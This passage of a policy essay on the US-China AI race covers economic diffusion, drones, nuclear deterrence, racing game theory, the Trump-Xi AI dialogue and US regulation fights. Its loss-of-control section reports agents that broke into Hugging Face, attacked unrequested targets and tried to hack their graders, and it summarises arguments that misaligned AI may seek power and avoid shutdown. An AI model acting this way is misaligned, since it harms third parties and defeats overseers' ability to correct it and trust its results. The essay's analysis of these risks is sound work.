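The United States then overtook Britain in the decades before 1914. American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. The usual explanation would make Germany the more likely country to overtake Britain, since it led the world in synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry.

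The last case is Japan, which took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because the United States used computers across more of its economy and had more people who could write software.

Ding compares when and where productivity rose in each case. The gains should come early and in a few industries if new industries were the cause, but later and across many industries if diffusion was. Ding also tests statistically whether countries that trained software engineers better adopted computers faster. Three cases aren't many, and the statistical test doesn't cover whether faster adoption leads to national power. But the Japanese case is a reason not to assume that a country leading in one important industry will lead in everything.

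Ding thought the United States was better placed to spread AI because its computer scientists and AI specialists worked throughout the economy. China has since launched its AI+ Initiative to spread AI through its own economy. If the plan works, then under Ding's theory China would gain even if American companies kept the best models.

None of Ding's winners became a sole superpower by winning. In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, but the world became bipolar within a few years. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, wants America to win but expects a "bipolar" contest to last decades and AI to become an ordinary technology like electricity.

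Ding's historical argument may not apply to AI because it depends on a shortage of trained people. Britain needed mechanics to install its machines. If AI systems can redesign a factory, write its software and direct its robots, a country might adopt AI much faster than it adopted electricity.

### Drones, cyber operations and planning

In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", and gave AI-driven drones as his example. Drones are a good example because they are cheap and engineers can redesign them quickly. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024. With AI on board, a drone can keep following its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

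An army with better drone software still needs factories to build drones in large numbers, and the factories need motors, batteries and magnets. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, the metals that go into the strongest magnets. It would keep this advantage in a drone war even if its AI were slightly worse than America's, because a better model wouldn't give the Pentagon a supply of magnets.

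AI would help China most with weapons that are easy to mass-produce. Brooks and Wohlforth found that China had advanced fastest in weapons such as missiles, which take less time to learn to build. It struggled with jet engines and quiet submarines, which require decades of trial and error. In 2016 they likened China's nuclear attack submarines to American ones from the 1950s. Small drones are closer to missiles than to submarines in how long they take to learn to build, but most have a short range. They could cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but a ship or aircraft would have to carry them most of the way to California.

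Cyber operations require the least industrial capacity. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software can attack thousands of targets with almost no extra work. Shutting down ports, railways and military communications for even a few days could decide the opening phase of a war. The effect usually fades as the victim notices the attack, repairs its systems and changes its defences, all of which AI can help it do. China could do great damage this way and still not gain control of the American government.

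Planning is the hardest of the three to judge. AI could sort intelligence, choose targets and schedule supplies much faster than a human staff. Brooks and Wohlforth describe China's armed forces as rigidly hierarchical and short of combat experience, and better planning software might make up for some of those weaknesses. But junior officers would still need permission to act on what the software told them, and crews would still need training. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks could destroy Iraqi tanks from beyond the Iraqis' range, after the US Army had spent more than ten years bringing them into service and training people to use them.

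Germany rose faster, going from largely disarmed to conquering most of Europe in a few years during the 1930s and early 1940s. Brooks and Wohlforth think such a rapid rise would be much harder now because modern weapons are so complex. They could be wrong if AI makes cheap, simple weapons as useful as expensive ones.

### National power and the AI leaderboard

Because of these limits, Bauschard objects to Amodei's treating a lead in models as a lead in national power, though he accepts that America needs good AI, drones and cyber defences. National power also depends on finding minerals, generating electricity, training engineers, maintaining supply chains and moving equipment to a war. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

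Bauschard's example of a gap that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems couldn't detect the attacks, stop them or recover from them. That would be dangerous whichever country was ahead on general AI tests. I think he is right about leads of today's size, because a model that is six months better can't make up for a lack of shipyards.

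Aschenbrenner would reply that a country with superintelligence could use it to build the shipyard. If billions of AI engineers can design robots that build more robots, the leading country can also use its AI to solve problems with factories, minerals and training. Whether its AI lead would make it dominant then depends on how quickly physical industry could grow.

Forethought estimates that after AGI the stock of productive capital (machines, buildings and equipment) might double in about a year, though it now thinks faster growth is plausible after a burst of AI self-improvement. It puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If China had a fifth of that and doubled it every year while the rest of the world's capital didn't grow, China would match the rest of the world combined after two years and have eight times as much after five.

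This would be a huge change, and it partly answers Bauschard's objection, because bottlenecks that seem permanent today might last only a few years. But in two to five years, other countries could buy, steal or copy the robots and start growing too. The leader would have to prevent this while everyone could see what it was building.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are the main reason a much richer and better-armed country might still be unable to dominate a rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, discussed whether AI could change this in a March 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but it still can't force Russia to give up things it cares about deeply, because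 Russia can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war.

This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. An attacker could remove it by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

If China were the attacker, American submarines would be its biggest problem. America's land-based missiles are in fixed silos that China can already locate, but American submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works underwater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes to find them. But the US Navy could respond with decoys and jamming, and China would need an enormous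 number of sensors to cover even part of the ocean. Winter-Levy cited research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment. Suppose ten are at sea, and China has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, China has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 per cent each, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, because a sensor breakthrough might expose every submarine together. But China would then be risking its survival on a single new method it had never tried in a war.

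AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles around Russia and China. Analysts already have more satellite images than they can examine, and a model could narrow down the area to search. Defenders can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. The United States doesn't have these launchers, so this use of AI threatens China's deterrent more than America's. The US Navy was also quite good at tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. In this respect, an American lead in AI looks more dangerous to China than a Chinese lead does to America.

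To dominate every other state, China would have to disarm Russia too, including its mobile launchers. India, Britain and France also have nuclear weapons.

### Stopping the missiles and the orders to fire

Missile defence has been a disappointment for decades. The defender has less than 30 minutes to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help with tracking and with designing better interceptors, but decoys cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect defence against missiles wouldn't stop an underwater drone or a bomb smuggled into a port.

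Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. America's network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Breaking in might delay retaliation rather than prevent it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

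An attacker can't rehearse any of this against the real targets, because a test could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon similarly argues that AGI won't provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, so even a state with huge economic and military advantages couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

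Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could break the stalemate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he explains that the methods help each other, because a country with good missile defences can tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose America has 1,000 warheads at sea. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 50, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let five through. That might still mean losing five cities, which most leaders would consider far too many.

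Pimpale's case is strongest if AI improves so fast that defenders have no time to respond. Most of the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe depend on having that time, and Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Some countermeasures are simple enough to work anyway. For example, a country can hang nets over a road without advanced AI, but it needs to know that the nets still work.

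AI could make nuclear crises more dangerous well before it could let one country disarm another. A 2018 RAND report, quoted that year in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, found that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security". Karl Mueller adds in the 2025 collection that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead to an attack.

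### Which versions of the argument survive

The weak version of the claim, in which China sets standards and wins markets, remains plausible if an AI lead brings power through the economy. The middle version is also plausible by that route if China adopts AI faster than America does. Ding's history gives more reason to worry about faster Chinese adoption than about a Chinese lab releasing the best model.

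The military route mostly supports the middle version. China can already mass-produce drones and ships, and better AI could make them more effective near Taiwan. The United States might then be unable to protect its allies in Asia, but it would still have its own territory, its nuclear weapons and allies elsewhere.

The claim that losing the AI race would make China the sole superpower depends on AI overcoming nuclear deterrence. Even if China produced 90 per cent of the world's output and had the best conventional forces, it couldn't safely dictate terms to a country that could destroy its cities. For now, the evidence suggests that deterrence will survive, especially America's, because its submarines are so hard to find. I would change my mind if AI began producing new sensors and weapons faster than navies could adapt to them. Otherwise, a lasting Chinese lead in AI is more likely to strengthen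 China and weaken the United States than to make China the sole superpower.

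## Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

The fifth premise of the sole-superpower argument is that the contest is zero-sum. It isn't entirely zero-sum if the race could end in a disaster for both countries, such as losing control of a superintelligent AI. Even then, whether it is wise to hold back depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with coming second.

### Three games

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it takes 10 points of power from the other. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which both countries lose the same number of points. The chance of this is zero if both hold back, 10 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do. The second racer adds less danger than the first because one reckless project is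 enough to cause a disaster.

The tables give each country's expected points, with the United States first. In the first game, the catastrophe costs nothing.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| US races | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

This game is zero-sum because the two numbers in every box add up to zero. Neither country can lose by racing, and the two governments have nothing to negotiate about.

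Now suppose the catastrophe would cost each country 60 points.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −16, +4 |
| US races | +4, −16 | −9, −9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is still the better choice for each country whatever the other does, but if both race, each ends up with −9 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. Neither country can rely much on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own.

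If the catastrophe would cost 120 points, the game changes again.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −22, −2 |
| US races | −2, −22 | −18, −18 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The United States now does best by doing whatever China does. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that China will too. If the catastrophe would subtract 180 points, an 11 per cent chance is enough, and if it would subtract more than 200, the United States should hold back even if it is certain that China will race.

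The value of being first matters just as much. If the lone racer gains 20 points instead of 10, a catastrophe that means a loss of 120 points produces a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. With these probabilities, each country should race whatever the other does, unless the catastrophe is at least ten times as bad as losing the race. So two people who agree on how likely a disaster is can still disagree about racing if one of them thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction.

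### How rivals wear down each other's safety

Real developers also choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its s is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

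A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding rivals gives a team less reason to be careful, because it benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals.

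If the teams do know each other's skill and enmity is 1, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If a leader that is 0.2 ahead chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team would drop all its precautions and overtake it, because that team considers losing as bad as a disaster. When the two are almost level, the leader takes almost no precautions. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

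| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, when two teams know nothing about each other's skill, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the danger.

In this model, public tests and spying can make a race more dangerous by revealing how close the rivals are. Governments could still share methods for testing whether an AI system is safe without disclosing how capable their best systems are. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, but customers will pay more for an AI that reliably follows instructions. That gives labs some reason to be careful even in a close race, though perhaps not to guard against rare disasters.

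### Losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races carried the first two, but loss of control is new and would hurt the winner as well as the loser.

According to the paper, training rewards an AI for doing what its trainers want but doesn't reveal why the AI does it. A model with the wrong goals could behave well until it faced a new situation. Gaining power and resources and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal, so it might try to do these things even if it weren't hostile to people. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is expert opinion about something nobody has observed at full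 scale, and the paper also quotes a review that found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

Some direct evidence now comes from weaker systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet by hijacking other people's computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

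Chinese companies would suffer from that too. But $500 billion is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, so a government that feared permanent domination might still accept the risk. The expected disaster would have to be far worse for holding back to be the best choice regardless of what the rival did.

Criminals could also use either country's AI to harm both. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that people anywhere could misuse a powerful model, whether it came from San Francisco or Shenzhen. The United States therefore has a reason to want Chinese labs to have good safeguards, even as it tries to stay ahead of them.

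### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the beliefs that lead people to favour a race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate every other, they argue, China would see an American crash programme as a threat to its survival and have a strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary. American developers would be too rushed to make sure they could control what they built. If they managed to control it anyway, a few people in Washington would have enough power to endanger American democracy.

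The two researchers conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. I think they are right about the dangers, but their conclusion doesn't automatically follow. A country that believes superintelligence is decisive will also value winning more, which pushes the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion holds only if the shared dangers grow by more than the prize does.

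### Attacking before it is too late

A country that expects to lose permanently may try to stop its rival from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually attack data centres or the power plants that supply them. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and hope that fear of sabotage will keep everyone from trying to dominate. Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission, and Wang, of Scale AI, had both helped spread race framing.

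*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that officials could accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if their thinking resembled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, such officials would have an enmity close to 1.

The paper on the triple risk gives several reasons a preventive attack might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not set the rival back far enough, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a nuclear war. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the paper suggests a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

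A covert cyberattack seems much more likely than a missile strike, because the attacker could deny it and stop there. Sabotage might still be dangerous in itself. An engineer who finds that someone has tampered with a training run has to work out what else has changed, and a government in a hurry might not allow enough time for that.

The possibility of attack also weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States builds a large lead and then uses some of it for safety work. The paper objects that he assumes China would let this happen without starting a war. A bigger lead gives American developers more time to be careful but also gives Beijing more reason to interfere.

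### The case for racing anyway

The best argument for racing is that rivals care about relative power and have good reason to. If a trade deal made America 5 per cent richer and China 15 per cent richer, American consumers would be better off, but the US military would face a stronger opponent.

Even a small concern for relative power can rule out cooperation. In the stag hunt above, if the United States races alone, it gets −2 points and China gets −22. If Washington counts each point China loses as a tenth of a point gained, racing alone is worth −2 + 2.2 = 0.2 points to it, more than the 0 it gets when both hold back. If Beijing thinks the same way, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

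Promises about AI are also hard to verify. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

An AI agreement would fall between the two. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they couldn't easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would then stop working. According to the paper, joint research on safety might succeed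 even if limits on development fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would know more about how to control it.

A country that slows down while its rival cheats may fall behind, but that isn't always disastrous. Soviet cheating on germ weapons didn't give Moscow power over Washington, because the United States still had nuclear weapons. If AI leads are short or nuclear deterrence holds, the United States could survive a few months of Chinese cheating. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, it couldn't risk that, but a race would then also be most likely to end in war or loss of control over AI.

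The fifth premise is partly true. A gain in relative military power for one country is a loss for the other, whatever happens with AI safety. But both would lose from a war, a runaway AI or a terrorist with a powerful model. The race is zero-sum only if those dangers are negligible, which is harder to argue after the 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead

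In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes three steps meant to reduce the shared danger while keeping America ahead. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they can check its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they can verify.

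Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would overtake America if America simply slowed down. He suggested using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this reasoning, since the leader in its model can take more safety precautions and still win when its lead is larger.

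But the American lead is too short to provide the extra time he wants. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. American models are about six months ahead. Using a quarter of that lead, as he suggested to ChinaTalk, would give about six weeks. To get a year, the United States would need a much longer lead, or China would have to slow down as well.

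As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, China might slow down even without agreeing to if its labs depend heavily on copying American models. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, so relying on it would be risky.

Critics have attacked the plan for different reasons. Trump put keeping America's lead first, Beijing suspected that the plan was meant to hold China back, and some researchers want much stronger measures than pacing, including a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI.

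In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still wants talks with China alongside export controls. He also proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The White House had already endorsed some similar steps in a voluntary accord with American companies.

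A speed limit on American labs would be safest for the United States if outsiders could check whether Chinese labs were following a similar one. Amodei considers evaluators embedded in labs the key to checking such promises, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting American evaluators into DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese ones into Anthropic. Each government could use its own evaluators, but the other would then have to trust them.

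### The dialogue between Trump and Xi

China seemed keener than the United States on official talks at first. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but the US government had not when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. Officials held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

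Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue a standing arrangement and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House said the next round would take place by the end of November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says that some people likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

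The administration soon made clear that it wanted to commit to very little. Trump said at the time of the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

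Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more enthusiastic. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the countries' interests "will not always coincide". Sharing test methods is a sensible first step because teaching a Chinese lab to catch dangerous models makes Americans safer without giving the lab much help in building better ones.

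Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to American chips abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in November 2024, but it covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview urged American labs to keep their lead.

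The Shenzhen agreement is evidence against a completely zero-sum view, since both leaders saw something to gain from it in the same week as a new dispute over chips. But the promise committed them to little. Neither country had to slow its AI research, and neither can easily check whether the other's weapons require a human decision.

It isn't clear whether the separate dialogue held its November round. On 8 October a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when it would meet and was referred to the department responsible, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine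 Caixin still described the November round as a future event.

Those details matter in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled, and it was useful even though both went on building nuclear weapons. But a channel is useless if nobody answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

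Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a harder test of cooperation than a hotline, because each government might have to delay its own companies' products while trusting the other to do the same.

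## The race as a reason for lighter regulation

Since 2024, opponents of AI rules in the United States have repeatedly warned that regulation would let China win. This is premise 6 of the sole-superpower argument, that restraint at home would lose the United States the race. Opponents have used the warning against a California safety bill, copyright claims, state legislatures and Congress, with success about half the time.

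### California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047. According to Transformer, it was the first American proposal that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

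The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, as the campaign had wanted, but he gave a different reason. He objected that the bill covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

### OpenAI's requests and the Senate hearing

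In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its advice on the AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the company's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It argued that Chinese developers would use this work regardless of American law, so American developers would fall behind if they could not do the same.

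A rule that binds only one of two competitors puts that one at a disadvantage, but how much depends on what the rule costs it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, but it raised $13 billion from investors the same month. The Action Plan didn't address copyright. At its launch, Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they learned from, and that China didn't, but his remarks didn't change the law.

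On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz chaired a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", with Sam Altman among the witnesses. Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to copy European regulation. Altman, who had told senators two years earlier that the government should license powerful models, now said that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. Speakers at the hearing set out the case for a measure that the House passed two weeks later.

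### The ten-year ban on state laws

On 22 May, the House passed Trump's budget bill with a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Abiri, the measure's supporters warned that without it the United States would "lose the AI arms race to China".

In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Tennessee had a new law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

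The ban was less unpopular than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it, and many politicians who wanted to beat China still wanted their own states to be able to regulate AI.

### The Action Plan and the December order

Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for dominance, came out three weeks later. It told federal agencies to look for rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI-related funding. It was less hostile to regulation than its reputation suggests, since it also said Washington shouldn't interfere with prudent state laws and called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. California enacted SB 53 two months after the plan came out.

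On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. At the signing, he said the AI race would have only one winner, probably the United States or China, and that companies couldn't compete if they needed approval from 50 states. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

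Just over a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The order may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, but it didn't stop the states that mattered most to the large developers.

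### Money for candidates and advertisements

Supporters of lighter rules also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, the fund set up by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, has cited the threat from China since its launch in August 2025. Meta launched two political committees, one for California and one to support candidates for state office elsewhere. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. According to Transformer, the group's head said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

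Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But in a September 2026 poll cited in the same article, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

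The money may have decided some individual contests, but it hasn't bought a federal ban on state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their AI systems, an independent auditor to check that the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. They also said they would try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems.

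The accord was voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and quotes its suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

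Trump made the China claim less explicitly at another event that day, saying "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" without saying whom America was leading (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). He also turned down calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

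The accord has since become firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration set this deadline even though it says rules would make America lose its lead.

### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to quantify premise 6 in November 2025. He favours safety rules, which is a reason to go through his arithmetic carefully.

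He starts with a ten-to-one American lead in computing power. He then considers SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may do. The companies would also have to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or make a biological weapon, tell the government if it could, and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

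Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run tests like these, on annual budgets that Alexander guesses are $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected a model like GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI labs told him that paperwork, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested 1 per cent in total. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, the next likely demands.

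If training costs rise by 2 per cent and budgets stay the same, an American lab that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large (10 / 1.02).

To convert this into time, suppose the whole American lead comes from having ten times the compute, and each equal percentage increase in compute adds the same number of days to the lead. A rule that raises costs by a fraction c then uses up a share of the lead equal to log₁₀(1 + c). The table applies this to the six-month lead that tests suggest and to a two-year lead, the top of Alexander's estimated range for a tenfold advantage.

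| Rise in training costs | Compute advantage left | Loss from a six-month lead | Loss from a two-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 9.99 | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 2% (Alexander's total) | 9.8 | 2 days | 6 days |
| 20% (ten times his total) | 8.3 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 100% | 5 | 8 weeks | 7 months |

Even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would shorten a six-month lead by only two weeks. His guess about training costs is the weakest number. Testing alone, at $25 million, would add 2.5 per cent to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, but 25 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model. The same rules would therefore burden small developers much more, which is why the state laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

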